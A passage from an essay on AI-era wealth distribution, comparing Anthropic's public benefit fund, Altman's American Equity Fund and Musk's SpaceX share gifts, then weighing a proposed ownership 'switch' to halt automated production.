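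The same flexibility puts the fund at the philanthropic end of the scale. Anthropic's board may add another 2 per cent of the shares each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent, but does not have to. The company has not yet said what baseline it will measure the rise from, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, or who would be eligible for payments, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. It has promised more detail on how it will govern the fund and could still bind itself to fixed rules.

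Without such rules, recipients would have little recourse. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that under ordinary corporate law only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic has also given the power to choose some of its directors to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trustees might well defend the fund, but a laid-off worker paid from it would have no vote in choosing them.

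Elon Musk has predicted since 2023 that AI will bring a "universal high income", but he has not promised to pay it. Trammell and Ho list him among the supporters of a government basic income, which Congress could change or end however large it was.

Sam Altman's proposed American Equity Fund, which Congress has not created, would combine a basic income with some individual ownership. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he proposed taxing large companies 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, payable in shares, and landowners 2.5 per cent of the value of their land, payable in cash. Every adult citizen would receive part of both. Liu notes that Altman expected the fund to pay only about $13,500 a year after ten years. People would own the shares they had already received, but Congress would control future payments. Altman suggested a constitutional amendment to limit how far Congress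 could change the tax, and he wanted to stop people from selling future payments or borrowing against them.

In 2024 Altman also suggested giving everyone a share of the computing capacity of a future AI model, which they could use, sell or donate. The machines would remain in a company's data centres, and the share might lose much of its value if the company retired the model or banned some uses of it. Unless a law or contract prevented this, the share would be closer to a voucher from a single shop than to capital.

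Musk's gift of shares in SpaceX, which now also develops AI models, is the closest of these offers to universal basic capital. In October 2026 Musk promised one share to every child in America. The next month SpaceX (2026) announced that it would give one new share to every "currently active" Trump Account, a federally created investment account for children, and that Musk would match it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Free SpaceX Shares* reports that the company has not defined "currently active", so some families do not know whether their children qualify.

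SpaceX plans to transfer its shares in December 2026, and Musk plans to transfer his in June 2027. Before the transfers, either could back out, and American courts generally do not enforce a bare promise to make a gift. Once the shares arrive, neither can take them back, because the accounts are the children's private property. Musk has also promised another share every year, but neither he nor SpaceX has explained how that would work (Lin, 2026, *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*). Families relying on that yearly promise would be in much the same position as the donor islanders.

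The shares would give families very little income or control. Two were worth about $255 in late November. At a return of 4 per cent, a child would need roughly 3,900 of them to draw $20,000 a year. *Musk's SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts' stock rules to the test* (Almazora, 2026) explains that parents can neither refuse the shares nor sell them for years, so they cannot exchange them for a safer mix of investments. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its filing for its stock market listing, the children's shares will carry one vote each, while another class carries ten votes per share. If all 70 million accounts received two shares each, the children would together own about 1 per cent of the company and have about 0.2 per cent of the votes, compared with about 82 per cent for Musk.

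When Anthropic announced its fund, Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public instead. That would leave recipients less dependent on Anthropic's board, because it could not take the shares back. But a fund could direct more help to people who lost their jobs, whereas equal gifts of shares would give a millionaire's children as much as theirs.

### A switch for every owner

Even someone who owned plenty of shares would depend on courts and police to make a firm respect their ownership. Trammell and Ho's switch addresses this problem by letting owners turn off some of the machines if robots did all the work, as strikers now withhold their labour. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the idea may sound cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly, but they use it to show what direct control over capital would mean. They compare the case for spreading capital widely to the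 American Founders' argument that private guns protect neighbours as well as owners from an oppressive state.

In *Domination without Inequality?* (2018), Andreas Schmidt argued that equally matched gunslingers dominate each other, and that this gives republicans a reason to support gun control. Similarly, people who can all cut off what their neighbours live on might be free of one powerful benefactor but have thousands of smaller ones.

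Suppose 1,000 households jointly own an automated plant that makes all their food. How much the plant's switch protects and endangers them depends on who can use it.

| Who can stop production | Who gains protection | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one household | Every household | The other 999 |
| Any 200 households acting together | Groups of 200 or more | The other 800 |
| Any 501 households acting together | The majority | The other 499 |
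| Each household, for its own thousandth of the output | Hardly anyone | Hardly anyone |

A switch protects its owner only if using it would hurt somebody, so making it a stronger defence also makes it a greater threat. Spare capacity weakens both. If the plant could make 10 per cent more food than people ate, a few angry households could do little damage, but a few mistreated households would also have little leverage.

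Callum Zavos MacRae would not call this domination if all the households had equal power, and that may be the better use of the word. But a family would still be careful what it said to a neighbor who had a grievance and a switch, and having its own switch would not make it less careful. People here might have to please everybody, rather than the one man they had to please on the donor island.

Defenders of the switch could compare it to a strike, which also harms bystanders but is legal in most democracies. But a strike usually needs many people, costs the strikers their wages and leaves the machinery intact. A switch would be more like a strike if it could only pause production and at least 200 households had to use it together. Those households would need their own stored food to avoid going hungry with everyone else, and they would have to trust that the switch's maker had not kept a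 way to override it. Such a switch would not protect a household that the other 999 all wanted to exclude, which would still need a court to enforce its share.
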